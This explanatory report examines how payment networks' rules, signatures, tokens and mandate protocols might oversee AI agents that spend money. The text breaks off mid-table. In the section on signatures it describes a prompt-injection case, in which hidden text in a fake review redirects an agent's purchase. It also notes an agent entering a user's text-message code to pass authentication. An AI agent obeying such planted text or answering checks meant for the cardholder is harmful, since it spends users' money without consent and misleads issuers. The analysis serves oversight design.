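# Payment network rules as a means of overseeing AI agents that spend money

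## What is a payment rail, and why might its rules help to oversee AI agents?

A payment rail is a system that moves money between accounts, together with the rules its participants accept. Visa and Mastercard each run one for cards. Banks in many countries share rails for transfers that arrive within seconds, and newer rails move stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out steps towards a goal someone has set. Some agents can now spend money. For example, when a user asks for running shoes, the agent picks a pair, fills in the delivery address and pays.

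An agent with a card can also buy the wrong shoes, buy them ten times, or send the money to a fake shop. One proposal is to address these problems through the rail's rules rather than by changing the AI model. Whether this could work depends on what those rules already do, which is easiest to see by following a single purchase.

### A $120 pair of shoes

Suppose a shopper buys shoes online with a credit card. The shopper is the payer and the shop is the merchant. The issuer is the bank that gave the payer the card. The acquirer is the bank or processor that connects the merchant to the card network and is accountable to the network for that merchant. The network, such as Visa, carries messages between the issuer and the acquirer, works out what they owe each other and writes the rules, but it holds neither the shopper's account nor the shop's.

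The payment starts with authorisation. When the shopper presses the button, the shop sends the card details and the amount to its acquirer, which passes a request into the network. The network identifies the issuer from the opening digits of the card number and forwards the request to it. The issuer checks that the card is active, that $120 fits within the credit limit and that the purchase doesn't look like fraud, then sends an approval or a refusal back along the same path. This takes a second or two. An approval reserves $120 of the shopper's credit, but no money has moved yet.

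Lawyers instead use "authorisation" to mean the payer's consent to the payment. In most card fraud, the issuer approves a charge that the cardholder never consented to.

Clearing comes next, often when the shoes ship. The shop submits the final amount, and the acquirer sends a record of the sale through the network to the issuer, which posts it to the shopper's account. Settlement follows, usually within a day or two, when the banks pay each other. The network adds up what each bank owes and is due across all its transactions, so each bank makes or receives a single net payment. If the shop's card fee were 2.5% (fees vary widely), the acquirer would credit the shop with $117. The issuer would typically keep most of the other $3, and the network and the acquirer would share the rest. The shopper owes the issuer the full $120.

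Timing matters for oversight because the issuer decides within a second or two, when it knows the card, the shop and the amount but usually not which items are being bought. The network's rules still bind both banks afterwards, so if the payer disputes the payment, the issuer can seek a chargeback, which is a reversal through the network.

This purchase is a pull payment, in which the merchant's side asks for the money and the payer's bank agrees to release it. A bank transfer is a push payment, in which the shopper tells their own bank to send the $120 to the shop's account. The bank checks the shopper's identity and balance, takes the money out and sends it. On an instant rail, the shop has it within seconds. Because the merchant's side makes no request and the money moves as soon as the payment is approved, nearly all the useful checking has to happen before the bank sends the money. Getting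 it back later tends to depend on the goodwill of the recipient's bank, or on a law that makes banks refund certain victims.

### Who writes the rules

Card rules are mostly set by private contract. According to Visa's public page about its rules, the rulebook governs the financial institutions that join its network. The rules normally apply to a merchant through the acceptance agreement it signs with its acquirer, and Visa's page refers merchants to that agreement for further requirements. The published edition of the rulebook leaves out proprietary material and some network security details.

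The contracts govern even the details of ordinary sales. In general, a merchant may not set a minimum purchase, add a surcharge or insist on seeing identification before taking a Visa card. A bank that issues cards may not block all transactions from a particular location or type of merchant, unless local regulation requires the block or Visa has allowed a temporary one because of an immediate fraud threat. An issuer that chose on its own initiative to bar AI agents from a whole type of merchant might break that rule.

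Statute sits above the contracts. Visa's ban on surcharges gives way where the law says merchants must be free to add them, and most US states permit surcharges on credit cards. Visa also has to follow US trade sanctions, whatever its member banks abroad would prefer. For payments by agents, Wilson Sonsini's *Agentic Payments Playbook*, a law firm's guide for developers, lists the main American sources:

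- the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its Regulation E, for electronic transfers to and from consumer accounts;
- the Truth in Lending Act and its Regulation Z, for consumer credit, including credit cards;
- Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, for wholesale wire transfers and certain instant payments;
- the common law of agency, which settles when one party's acts bind another.

So the same $120 comes under different law depending on whether the agent uses a credit card, a debit card or a transfer.

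Payment networks can change their rulebooks faster than legislatures can change statutes, and Visa has already changed its rulebook to cover agents. Another law firm, FBT Gibbons, reports that by April 2026 Visa's core rules had specific provisions for agent transactions. These require identity verification to Visa's specifications and the use of a token, a substitute for the card number that works only under set conditions. Mastercard's public transaction rules did not mention agents at that time, and the company was handling them through product programmes. FBT Gibbons suggests that the most important rules for commerce by agents may already exist in rulebooks like these.

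### The argument for oversight through payments

Set out in steps, the proposal runs as follows.

1. An agent that acts in the economy must often pay.
2. Its payments cross a few gatekeepers, chiefly card networks and banks.
3. Those gatekeepers already identify parties, cap amounts, assign losses and reverse payments.
4. They can do so without access to the AI model.
5. Therefore their rules can constrain agents, whoever built the model.

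Payment rules are appealing largely because they can be enforced without access to the model. Most other ways of overseeing an AI system depend on its developer to test, monitor or retrain it. A card issuer can decline a $900 charge on a card with a $120 limit without the developer's help and without knowing why the agent attempted it. This works equally well whether the agent uses a leading laboratory's product or a free model that someone runs at home.

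A payment network's scale also helps with oversight. Visa's network covers 5.2 billion payment credentials, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026), and a change to one rulebook can reach the banks behind all of them.

The card companies make their own version of this case. Most of the industry had been asking how AI would shape payments, but Visa's *The rise of Agentic Commerce* (2025) considers how payments would shape AI, and predicts that they will become an increasingly relevant gateway. Jack Forestell, Visa's product chief, says in it that banks and sellers, as well as users, will have to trust agents with payments. In July 2026, Mastercard's executives argued that agents will rely on cards because a payment still needs identity checks, consumer protections and dispute rights, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Says Cards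 Will Power Agentic Commerce*.

These are at least partly sales pitches. In an interview for Sataua's *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (2026), Phil Bruno of the payments company ACI Worldwide called the card companies' race "a land grab for infrastructure standards". A network that profits from each transaction has an incentive to overstate how many must pass through it. FBT Gibbons also warns that whoever decides which agents may pay holds market power, which may eventually draw scrutiny under competition law.

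Some of these premises are stronger than others. Agents must often pay when shopping and in much business activity, but an agent can leak a customer list or delete a company's files without spending any money, and payment rules can't prevent that. The claim that there are only a few gatekeepers is already in doubt. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the analytics firm Chainalysis has counted more than 138 million agent payments on a single blockchain, Base. Payments there need not go through a card network.

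The claim about existing powers is sound as a description of how networks treat people and firms. Carrying those powers over to agents takes several more assumptions:

- The network can tell that an agent is acting, and for whom.
- Someone can check the agent's purchase against what the user asked for.
- The harm shows up in things a payment limit can catch, such as the amount or the merchant.
- The loss lands on a party that could have prevented it.
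- The gatekeeper can see enough to notice bad conduct, and has some hold over whoever is behind it.
- The agent can't avoid a strict rail by switching to a lax one.
- Firms change their behaviour when payment rules change.

None of these is obviously false, and none follows from the fact that card networks work tolerably well for human shoppers.

### Preventing, recording and assigning responsibility

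A payment rule can constrain an AI agent by preventing a payment, recording it, or assigning responsibility for it afterwards. A rule may do one of these well and not do the others at all.

Say the user asks an agent for one pair of running shoes in size 9, for no more than $120. A spending limit would stop the agent from ordering two pairs for $240, but not from ordering one pair in size 6 for $120, because the amount and the shop are both allowed. A record of the user's request would show that the agent got it wrong, but not who should bear the cost if the shop refuses a return. That requires a rule assigning the $120 to the shop, the issuer, the user or the agent provider, which is the company whose platform lets the user place orders through the agent.

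Mastercard's recent products show that preventing a payment, recording who authorised it and deciding who is responsible for it can be separate jobs. Sataua reports that the company launched a virtual card for agents on 17 September 2026. The cardholder can prevent payments by capping the agent's spending, restricting it to certain retailers or requiring approval before checkout. Mastercard has also developed a record called Verifiable Intent, which is meant to show who gave the agent legal authority and what it was allowed to buy. When asked who would be responsible for an incorrect, fraudulent or unauthorised purchase, Mastercard referred to this record but did not say who would ultimately be responsible for a purchase outside the instructions.

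Mastercard raises the same question on a public page about its standards work. It imagines an agent that buys the wrong briefs and asks whether the retailer, the agent's developer or the user should be responsible for the mistake. It says it is writing standards with partners, including the AI platforms, to settle this.

The jobs support one another. Wilson Sonsini advises developers to send high-value payments to a human for review, to log what the agent does, and to tie each agent to a verified person with authority over the funds. Without the log and the verified person, a rule about responsibility is hard to apply. A party that expects to bear the loss also has a reason to pay for better prevention.

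### How far agent payments had got by late 2026

Visa's 2025 paper divides agent payments into four stages. In the first, the AI only makes recommendations. In the second, it starts a checkout, but the user confirms each payment. In the third, it makes low-risk purchases by itself within tight limits, and in the fourth, it manages complex buying with little human input. When Visa wrote the paper, most use was in the first stage.

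Some of the agent payments companies have announced since then are demonstrations. According to The Paypers (2026), Mastercard says it has completed "several" live payments by an agent in Europe this year, wording that suggests a test. When Mastercard announced New Zealand's first authenticated agent transactions, with the bank Westpac, it said its Agent Pay programme had launched in the United States and was in pilots in Australia, the United Arab Emirates and Latin America.

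Agents came into ordinary use with mass-market personal agents, especially Muse, which Meta introduced in September 2026. Mastercard's head of product, Jorn Lambert, called their arrival "a bit of a turning point" in an interview for Roberts's *AI agents are shopping like never before* (2026). But Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, told investors in October that its agent business would remain "very small" compared with the rest of Visa's business through the next four quarters, according to Hobart-Williams's *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (2026). Visa processes 281 billion transactions a year and did not disclose how many came from agents.

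The best figure for a specific period comes from Stripe, a payment processor whose digital wallet connects AI assistants to users' bank accounts. Stripe recorded $20 million in orders placed by agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026, according to a New York Times report cited in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026). Compared with the $40 billion in total payments Stripe handled over the same days of 2025, that is about five cents in every hundred dollars, and probably less if Stripe's total grew over the year. The figure covers only one processor and may miss agents that Stripe can't recognise. For comparison, US consumers spent $15.6 billion online on Cyber Monday alone, according to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026).

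Other figures are harder to use. According to Hobart-Williams, Mastercard cited an estimate in July, before Muse existed, that agents mediated 0.4% of online purchases worldwide and 0.2% of their value. By that estimate, the average agent purchase is half the size of an ordinary one. Yet Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which draws on the fraud-prevention company's own network of merchants, puts the average agent order at $218, against $98 for direct purchases. The two sources presumably count different things. Forter also reports 197 times as many agent orders as in the 2025 peak season, which mostly reflects how few there were in 2025.

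People's reluctance to give up the final decision explains some of this. In a survey reported in Wahba's *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (2026), 54% of adults used AI for at least one shopping task, but 23% trusted it to handle transactions. In research for ACI Worldwide that Sataua cites, only 7% of British and American fashion shoppers would let an assistant buy without approval, even under conditions set beforehand. Muse, as Sataua described it in September, presents each purchase to the user for final approval.

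Some AI agents check out through a commerce protocol, in which the store hands its checkout to the agent and so knows that the buyer is an agent. Others, including Muse, fill in the forms on the store's web pages as a shopper would. Forter found that the share of agent orders placed this second way rose from 15% in the week of 7 September, before it had first detected Muse, to 80% in the week of 23 November. Orders placed through the web pages can look like any other to the store and the card issuer.

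## How does a payment network know that an agent is acting, and for whom?

A bank can apply a rule about AI agents only if it can tell which payments agents made. Card systems make this difficult because their designers assumed that either the cardholder or a merchant starts every payment. Banks have also spent years tuning their fraud checks to catch software.

Suppose the shopper asks an agent on Monday to buy the running shoes once the price falls to $120. At 3 a.m. on Thursday, while the shopper is asleep, the agent finds them at that price in a shop the shopper has never used and tries to pay.

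### Two categories of payment

Card networks sort payments by who starts them. In a cardholder-initiated transaction, the cardholder takes part at the moment of payment, for example by pressing the button at an online checkout. In a merchant-initiated transaction, the merchant charges a stored card using permission the cardholder gave earlier, as a gym does for its monthly fee.

Each merchant-initiated charge must refer to an earlier payment in which the cardholder took part. When someone joins a gym, for example, they prove who they are and pay the first fee themselves. The network gives that payment a reference number, which Mastercard calls a Trace ID and Visa calls an Original Transaction Identifier. FBT Gibbons explains that this number links every later charge to the payment the member authenticated.

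The shoe purchase fits neither category. If the shop labels it cardholder-initiated, the issuer may want a response from the cardholder, who is asleep. If the shop labels it merchant-initiated, the shop needs a reference number from an earlier payment, and the shopper has never paid this shop. The shopper couldn't have arranged an earlier payment on Monday, because the agent didn't choose the shop until Thursday. An agent that reorders coffee from a shop where its user already has a stored card has less trouble, because there is an earlier payment to refer to.

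FBT Gibbons found no dedicated category for purchases by AI agents in Visa's or Mastercard's rules. Visa's new provisions do specify what an agent's payment must include, but in April 2026 banks in Mastercard's network still had to infer this from older rules on stored cards, authentication and disputes.

### How 3-D Secure looks for a person

3-D Secure is a protocol for checking that the person paying online is the cardholder. It runs before authorisation, in the sense of the issuer's approval:

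1. The shop's software collects up to 150 pieces of data about the purchase and the device. They include the browser's settings, the approximate location of the internet address, and behaviour such as typing rhythm.
2. The shop sends the data through the card network to the issuer's Access Control Server, a computer that runs the check for the issuer.
3. The server estimates the risk. If the data look normal for this cardholder, it authenticates the payment silently, and the shopper notices nothing.
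4. If the data look unusual, the server issues a challenge. The shopper might have to type in a code from a text message or scan a fingerprint in the bank's app.
5. The shop receives the result and includes proof of it when it asks the issuer to approve the payment. The result can also affect who bears the loss if the payment turns out to be fraudulent.

An agent tends to fail the silent check because it runs in a data centre. Its internet address belongs to a cloud company, and it may use a browser with no screen, so the server has no typing or scrolling to measure. In an interview for Daly's *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (2026), Lev Brodsky of the payments company FinteqHub says that a 3 a.m. purchase from a cloud server looks suspicious to a fraud system but is routine for an agent working for its owner.

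The server therefore issues a challenge. The agent has no finger to scan and no phone to receive a code, so it can't complete the challenge and the payment times out.

The payment won't always fail. An agent working inside the user's own browser would produce data more like that of an ordinary purchase, and a user who is awake could answer the challenge. An agent that can read its user's text messages could also enter the code itself. That would arguably be worse than a failed payment, because the issuer would have evidence that the cardholder was present when only software was.

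### Strong customer authentication

Shops in the United States can generally choose whether to use 3-D Secure. In the UK and the EU, the law usually requires the kind of check it performs. The requirement, strong customer authentication, obliges the payer to prove their identity with two independent factors from different categories:

- something only the payer knows, such as a password;
- something only the payer has, such as a phone;
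- something the payer is, such as the owner of a fingerprint.

For an online payment, the proof must also apply to a specific amount and payee. If a shopper approves €120 for one shop, the resulting code won't work for €900 at another. This protects people from criminals who alter a payment after the payer has approved it, but it makes it awkward for an agent to pay when the shopper is away. If the shopper gives the agent a task on Monday without knowing which shop it will buy from, and the agent finds the shop and price on Thursday, the shopper isn't there to approve them.

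The rules have exemptions, including for some small or low-risk payments, and once a payer has authenticated an arrangement, the merchant can make later charges without the payer present. A person therefore doesn't have to be present at every payment, but lawmakers didn't write these exceptions for agents that choose among unfamiliar shops.

FBT Gibbons describes two technical workarounds. In one, a shop or payment platform starts a 3-D Secure check without the cardholder and links it to permission that the cardholder authenticated earlier. The other uses an exemption for secure corporate payments, which covers virtual cards and cards that a third party holds for a company. Neither was meant for consumers' shopping agents, and whether either works depends on how strict the card issuer is.

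### Tokens and passkeys

The card networks' longer-term solution is to verify the person earlier, when they set up the agent or approve an instruction, and then give the agent its own credential.

That credential is a token, which the network can restrict to one agent, one shop or one amount. Phone payments already work in a similar way. Cloudflare, which screens web traffic for online shops, says in a guide for merchants that a shop that can accept Apple Pay can also accept an agent's token.

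Basis Theory, a company that stores card details for other businesses, describes the steps a user takes before an agent can pay in its developer guide *Agentic Credentials for Purchases*. The user enters a one-time code to confirm that the card is theirs, creates a payment passkey and approves the purchase. The agent can then collect a token and use it at checkout.

A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys. The user keeps the private key, typically on their phone, and the network or bank keeps the matching public key. When the user approves something, the phone signs a new message with the private key, but only after the user unlocks that key with a fingerprint, face or PIN. The network or bank then checks the signature with the public key. This can supply two authentication factors at once, such as the phone and the fingerprint.

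Visa says its passkeys link each agent transaction to a verified user and that user's explicit instruction, and support compliance with strong customer authentication. Visa used passkeys for every transaction completed in Agentic Ready, its European testing programme. According to medianet's *Visa erweitert „Agentic Ready“-Programm auf Händler, Acquirer und Zahlungsdienstleister* (2026), more than 40 European banks had joined the programme by November 2026, and more than 85 merchants, acquirers and other payment firms were starting.

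How much a passkey proves depends on when the user uses it. Visa's *Intelligent Commerce* (2025) describes a process for developers in which the agent lists options, the user picks one, and only then does the agent fetch the token. The user can approve the actual shop and price, much as in an ordinary purchase. In the example of the shoes bought on Thursday, the passkey could show only that the shopper approved Monday's instruction. Whether that instruction covered that pair from that shop depends on the mandate, the record of what the shopper authorized.

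The network can also learn from the token something about who is acting. In Cloudflare's sample order for headphones, the payment data include the token, an identification number for the company that requested it, and a cryptogram, a one-time code showing that the token is genuine and in legitimate use. If that company is an agent provider, the network can infer that an agent is probably paying.

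Visa (2026) announced in June that it was adding more detail to tokens, including the type of transaction, where the token is being used and who is making the payment. It is also adding a signal of how trustworthy a token seems, based on how the user or provider set it up and how it has been used since. Issuers could use both when deciding whether to approve a payment. This information may matter more to issuers than any signature the shop receives, because issuers never see the agent's visit to the shop's website.

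### How the Trusted Agent Protocol works

A shop has to decide how to treat an agent long before the agent pays for anything. To the shop, an agent looks much like a scraper, which is software that copies product pages in bulk. Unless the shop can tell them apart, it has to either admit scrapers along with agents or block both and lose the agents' purchases.

Visa published the Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025, having developed it with Cloudflare, to help shops tell the difference. According to Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025), a shop needs to know whether the agent is legitimate, whether it acts for a specific authenticated user, and whether it has valid instructions to buy. The protocol has three signed elements, which Cloudflare's *Trusted Agent Protocol* names as follows:

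- **Agent Recognition Signature.** This identifies the agent's registered key and shows whether the agent has come to browse or to pay.
- **Consumer Recognition Object.** This carries information that helps the shop recognise the customer, such as an email address, a loyalty number or a Payment Account Reference, which identifies a card account without revealing the card number.
- **Agentic Payment Container.** This carries payment data in the form the shop wants for its checkout.

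The recognition signature uses a pair of keys, as a passkey does, but the agent's developer holds the private key. The developer registers with Visa, which publishes the public key in a directory. When the agent opens a page on the shop's site, its software signs a short text that includes the site's address and the page's path. The text also includes a start time, an expiry time, the name of the key, a nonce (a value the agent uses only once) and a tag that shows whether the agent is browsing or paying.

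Many shops will leave the checking to a company such as Cloudflare. Lohe and Allen, in *Securing agentic commerce*, list the steps Cloudflare takes:

1. Confirm that the request includes a signature.
2. Find the public key it names, fetching it from the directory if necessary.
3. Confirm that the current time falls between the start and expiry times.
4. Confirm that nobody has used the nonce recently.
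5. Check the tag.
6. Rebuild the text that the agent should have signed.
7. Use the public key to check the signature against that text.

In Cloudflare's guide, a signature is valid for eight minutes. If a criminal copied the agent's request to the shoe shop, the nonce would stop them from resending it, and the site address would stop them from using it at another shop. Both protections depend on the checking software being correct. Cloudflare warns that a mistake in reading the signed fields could let a signature for one shop work at another. It also found that Visa's specification left one detail of a signing method ambiguous, so Cloudflare's software tries both interpretations.

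The consumer and payment elements are weaker evidence than their names suggest. Legal Context Protocol's *Visa TAP Integration*, a third-party technical note, says the sender signs both with the same private key it uses for the web request. If so, the consumer element is the agent provider's statement about whom the agent represents, and the user has not signed it. A provider that attached the wrong customer's email address would still produce a valid signature. The token inside the payment element is better evidence, because it comes from Visa and the cardholder had to enrol the card first.

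The issuer can still decline a payment with a valid signature for lack of funds or suspected fraud. FBT Gibbons writes that the protocol itself rejects purchases beyond the user's limits, but none of Cloudflare's seven steps compares the purchase with a limit. Cloudflare instead attributes the network's controls to Visa Intelligent Commerce, the wider programme that issues the tokens.

Mastercard's Agent Pay uses the same method of signing web requests, with a separate directory for the agents Mastercard registers. American Express also plans to build on that method, according to Lohe and Allen. Agent Pay includes Mastercard's own agent tokens, and in March 2026 the company added its Verifiable Intent record, as PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* reported.

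### Who gets into the directory

These checks depend on the network's decision to admit an agent. In June 2026, Visa announced a directory of agents and merchants it has verified, according to Digital Watch's *Visa expands AI and stablecoin tools for programmable commerce* (2026). By late October, Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production and expected the number to double in the coming months, PYMNTS reported.

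Because the networks keep separate directories, an agent provider may have to register with each one, and a shop has to know which directory to consult. On 10 September 2026, Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International said they had begun work on a shared "know-your-agent" framework, a name that echoes the know-your-customer checks banks run on people. According to The Straits Times' *Payment firms Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up* (2026), the framework would let card networks, digital wallets and marketplaces recognise one another's trusted agents. Each company would keep its own approval process, so an agent that Visa accepts could still fail Ant's checks. The companies are working through BuildFin.ai, a platform convened by Singapore's central bank.

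Business payments are an easier place to start, because the parties often know each other already. Daly describes a live pilot in which an agent pays invoices that the buyer has approved. Billtrust, which handles the supplier's side, uses the Trusted Agent Protocol to authenticate the agent, and the payments firm BILL then completes the payment. In a separate test, J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit, Kinexys, checked the identity and signed mandate of an agent from the South Korean card company Hyundai Card before Kinexys's own agent could make a currency trade, refuse it or pass it to a human. This test involved a single known agent on each side, whereas an online shop has to handle agents it has not dealt with before.

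Registration is voluntary, and someone who runs a free model at home probably has no key in Visa's directory. A shop can therefore learn very little from a missing signature, since the visitor could be a human, an unregistered agent or a criminal's bot. Cloudflare lets the shop decide whether to refuse unsigned requests, accept them or apply its usual bot checks. Agents that fill in a shop's web forms could sign their requests too, because the signature is sent with ordinary web traffic, but the protocol can't make them.

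Shops can use other evidence alongside the signature. Akamai, another company that screens web traffic, combines the protocol's signals with checks on behaviour and network data, according to Visa. These checks may catch some agents that don't identify themselves, but they also risk blocking human shoppers.

Issuers still lack a common way to tell when an agent is involved. In September, EMVCo (2026), the technical body that maintains 3-D Secure and other card standards, published a draft framework for agent payments. EMVCo says it "may consider" know-your-agent tools and a standard indicator for agent-made transactions. It also expects the framework to help identify changes to 3-D Secure, so 3-D Secure has not yet been adapted for agents. The draft was open for comment until 30 September, and nobody has to adopt it yet, as PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments*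 notes. Until a shared indicator exists, an issuer has to rely on each network's tokens or guess from the data it receives.

### What each signature proves

Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* says that validating the signature ensures a request is authentic, unaltered and from a trustworthy source. The cryptography supports the first two claims, provided the private key is still secret. The third depends on whether Visa was right to admit the agent. If someone steals the private key, they can send requests that pass every check until Visa withdraws the matching public key and shops stop using their stored copies of it.

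| Evidence | What a valid check shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Recognition Signature | Someone with the registered key sent this request to this site and page within the allowed time, to browse or to pay | Which model ran and why it made the request |
| Consumer Recognition Object | The key's holder says the request is for this customer | Whether the customer wanted the purchase |
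| Agentic Payment Container | The key's holder supplied these payment data | Whether the purchase matches the instruction |
| Token and cryptogram | The network issued this credential and accepts its use here | Whether the agent chose the right item |
| Passkey approval | Someone who could unlock the user's device approved a request | Whether a later purchase stays within that approval |

The signature can show which registered platform sent a request, but not which AI model ran. The example key in Cloudflare's guide is named "visa/chatgpt-prod", which refers to a service rather than a model. If the provider replaced the model, or sent some requests to a cheaper one, it could keep signing with the same key and the shop would see no difference. An investigator who wanted to know whether a particular model kept buying the wrong sizes would need the provider's records.

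The signature also doesn't show that the model behaved well. Suppose a fake review on the shop's page contains hidden text telling agents to buy the $119 insoles instead of the shoes. An agent that obeys is still running on a registered platform, so its request has a valid signature, and the price is within the user's limit. Similar attacks work in research settings. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (Louck et al., 2026) showed that an agent can manipulate a cart within limits the user approved. A network might remove a platform whose agents often fall for such tricks, but it would have to learn of the problem from disputes or complaints.

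Engineers working on related protocols also distinguish between holding a key and having permission. *Channel-Bound Agent Acceptance* (2026), a draft that individuals submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, requires an agent to prove that it holds a key and is using a particular connection. Under the draft, this proof doesn't authorise any task. Authorisation requires a separate grant from a trusted authority.

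The signature is least informative when several agents cooperate. One company's agent might search for shoes, another's might rate the shops, and a third company's might check out. Only the third agent sends the order to the shop, so only its platform's key appears. If the second agent recommended a fake shop, the payment record would wrongly identify the third agent's company instead of the second's.

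*Provable Authority* (2026) notes an earlier proposal to give each running copy of an AI system an identifier that links it to an accountable person or company. This would be more precise than a key for a whole platform, because it would show which copy placed the order. An investigator would still need a record of what the agents told one another to find out which one had recommended the fake shop.

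## Can a user's instruction be made checkable?

Suppose the shopper tells an agent to "buy trail-running shoes under $150 by Friday". A friend would fill in the gaps with common sense, but payment software can only make simple comparisons, such as whether one number is larger than another or whether a product code is on a list. For the software to check the agent's purchase, the instruction has to become a mandate, a recorded grant of authority that specifies what the agent may buy, from whom, for how much and until when.

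In September 2025, Google announced one of the most detailed designs for making a user's instruction checkable, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). Its first version had an "intent mandate" for the shopper's conditions and a "cart mandate" for the final purchase. *Agents of Commerce*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, illustrated the intent mandate with a purchase of running shoes, in which the agent would ask the shopper for details such as a maximum price, size and colour.

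Agent Payments Protocol's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* replaces that pair with a Checkout Mandate for the goods and a Payment Mandate for the money. Each starts out "open", with conditions for a purchase the agent hasn't yet found. It becomes "closed" when the agent applies it to a particular cart.

### Turning the sentence into fields

If the agent finds three suitable models at two shops on Monday, the open mandates might contain these terms:

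| The shopper's words | Field | Value |
|---|---|---|
| "trail-running shoes" | Acceptable items | Product codes and titles for three models in size 9 |
| (implied) | Quantity | 1 |
| (not mentioned) | Allowed merchants and payees | The two shops |
| "under $150" | Amount range | US dollars, maximum 14999 |
| "by Friday" | Execution date | No later than 23:59:59 on Friday |

The maximum is 14999 because the field is in cents and "under $150" excludes $150. The Agent Payments Protocol's own documentation, *AP2*, defines the maximum as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives 100.50, which presumably means dollars.

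Each open mandate also includes the agent's public key, so no other agent can use the mandate. The specification recommends an expiry time just long enough for the agent to finish. The sample mandates last an hour, but this one would have to last until Friday.

A shopper who says "by Friday" may mean that the shoes should arrive by then, but the execution date only limits when the agent may pay. The Agent Payments Protocol's *Checkout Mandate* defines only two kinds of condition on a purchase, one for the shops and one for the items, and neither covers delivery. Developers can invent new conditions, but software that doesn't recognise a condition must treat it as failed. A delivery condition would therefore block purchases at every shop that hadn't yet added support for it.

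The protocol captures "trail-running shoes" less well than any other part of the instruction. It matches an item by its code, often the shop's own stock number, and can't check whether a shoe suits trails. The agent therefore has to find candidates before the shopper signs, and it can't switch to a better pair it finds later. Conditions are optional, so the agent could leave out the list of items to be able to switch, but the mandate would then also allow it to buy a $140 tent from either shop.

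Both the old intent mandate and the new product list depend on the agent understanding the request. According to the specification, how the agent turns the request into the list is "outside of the scope".

### Who signs and who checks

With the shopper away at the time of purchase, AP2 works like this:

1. The agent drafts the open mandates and sends them to a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code with no language model involved.
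2. The shopper reads the terms and approves them, for example with a fingerprint. The trusted surface signs the mandates and returns them to the agent.
3. On Thursday, the agent fills a cart. The shop signs a description of it, including the items and the price.
4. The agent writes closed mandates for this cart and signs them with its own key. They include a hash of the shop's description, which is a short code that would change if anyone altered the description.
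5. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, compares the closed Payment Mandate with the shopper's conditions. If they match, it releases a payment token.
6. The shop compares the cart with the conditions in the Checkout Mandate and starts the payment. Its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this cart.
7. The issuer decides whether to approve the payment, as it would for any other card purchase.
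8. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

Either the shopper or the agent provider can sign in the second step. The shopper signs with a key attached to a digital credential from a bank or another outside body. Alternatively, the provider obtains the shopper's consent and signs with its own key, so the shop has to trust the provider's word that the shopper agreed. The sample mandates in the documentation use this second method, with a key called "agent-provider-key-1". The provider must keep this key out of the agent's reach, or the agent could approve its own terms.

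AP2 also divides the information between two mandates. The shop receives the Checkout Mandate. The Payment Mandate goes to the credential provider, and may go on to the network and the issuer. It contains the shop's name, the amount, the card and the hash, but not the items. An issuer that received it could see the shopper's $149.99 limit, but not whether the agent was buying shoes or a tent. This protects the shopper's privacy, and the hash still lets someone match the two mandates in a later dispute.

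### A purchase that fails

Say the cheapest pair on the list costs $162 on Thursday, but the agent misreads a discount and tries to buy it. The shop signs a cart for 16200 cents, and the agent signs a closed Payment Mandate for the same amount. The credential provider compares 16200 with 14999, refuses to release a token and returns a receipt with an error code. The shop can't charge the card without the token, so the issuer never receives a request. The agent may then present the mandate for a different cart, because it has a receipt showing that the first attempt failed.

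Mandates handle this kind of mistake well. The specification requires ordinary code to do the checking, even at a company that uses AI agents for other parts of the sale, so a persuasive explanation from the agent makes no difference.

The limit applies to the whole payment, so a $145 pair with $17 of delivery and tax would fail at the same step. Some shoppers who say "under $150", however, mean the listed price.

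AP2 has a separate error for a condition that the checking software can't evaluate. The shop or credential provider can use this error to bring the shopper back to approve the actual cart, which turns a purchase made in the shopper's absence into one made with the shopper present.

The protocol is less strict about repeat purchases. An agent must not use the same open mandate for a second cart until it has a receipt rejecting the first, which should stop it from buying one pair from each shop. But the protocol leaves enforcement mainly to the agent provider's own software. Credential providers and networks may reject overlapping mandates, though the specification doesn't require them to.

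### Two other designs

OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) records much less. In ACP's *Delegate payment*, a request to create a payment token includes the card details and an "allowance". The allowance specifies one merchant, one checkout session, a maximum amount, a currency and an expiry time, and for now it permits a single use. The request has no field for the shopper's instruction or signature.

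The payment processor Checkout.com has a beta service for AI platforms, described in its *Agentic Commerce Protocol* documentation, that requires a signature on each request. The signature shows only that the request arrived intact from someone holding the platform's secret key, so it isn't evidence of what the shopper wanted.

An ACP token would protect well against theft, because a thief couldn't spend it at another shop or after it expired. It is a weaker check on the agent, because the cart already exists when the platform requests the token. If the agent had wrongly chosen the $162 pair, the platform could request a token with a maximum of $162, and the payment would go through. The shopper's $150 limit matters only if the platform stores and applies it. The design makes more sense when the shopper has just reviewed and approved the cart.

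Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google, is closer to AP2. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) describes a chain of signed layers:

- A credential provider signs the first layer, which links the shopper's identity and card to a key on the shopper's device. It lasts about a year.
- The shopper's device signs the second. If the shopper is approving a finished cart, this layer contains the final details and lasts about 15 minutes. If the agent will shop alone, it contains the conditions and the agent's public key, and lasts between 24 hours and 30 days.
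- The agent signs the third layer when it buys alone. One half goes to the payment network and the other to the merchant, and both expire after about five minutes.

Each signature certifies the key used to make the next one, so a checker can trace the agent's purchase back to the shopper's approval. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, says the issuer and the merchant each receive only the data they need.

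| | AP2, version 0.2 | ACP | Verifiable Intent, draft 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Shopper or agent provider, then the agent; the shop signs the cart | No shopper signature | Credential provider, shopper's device, then the agent |
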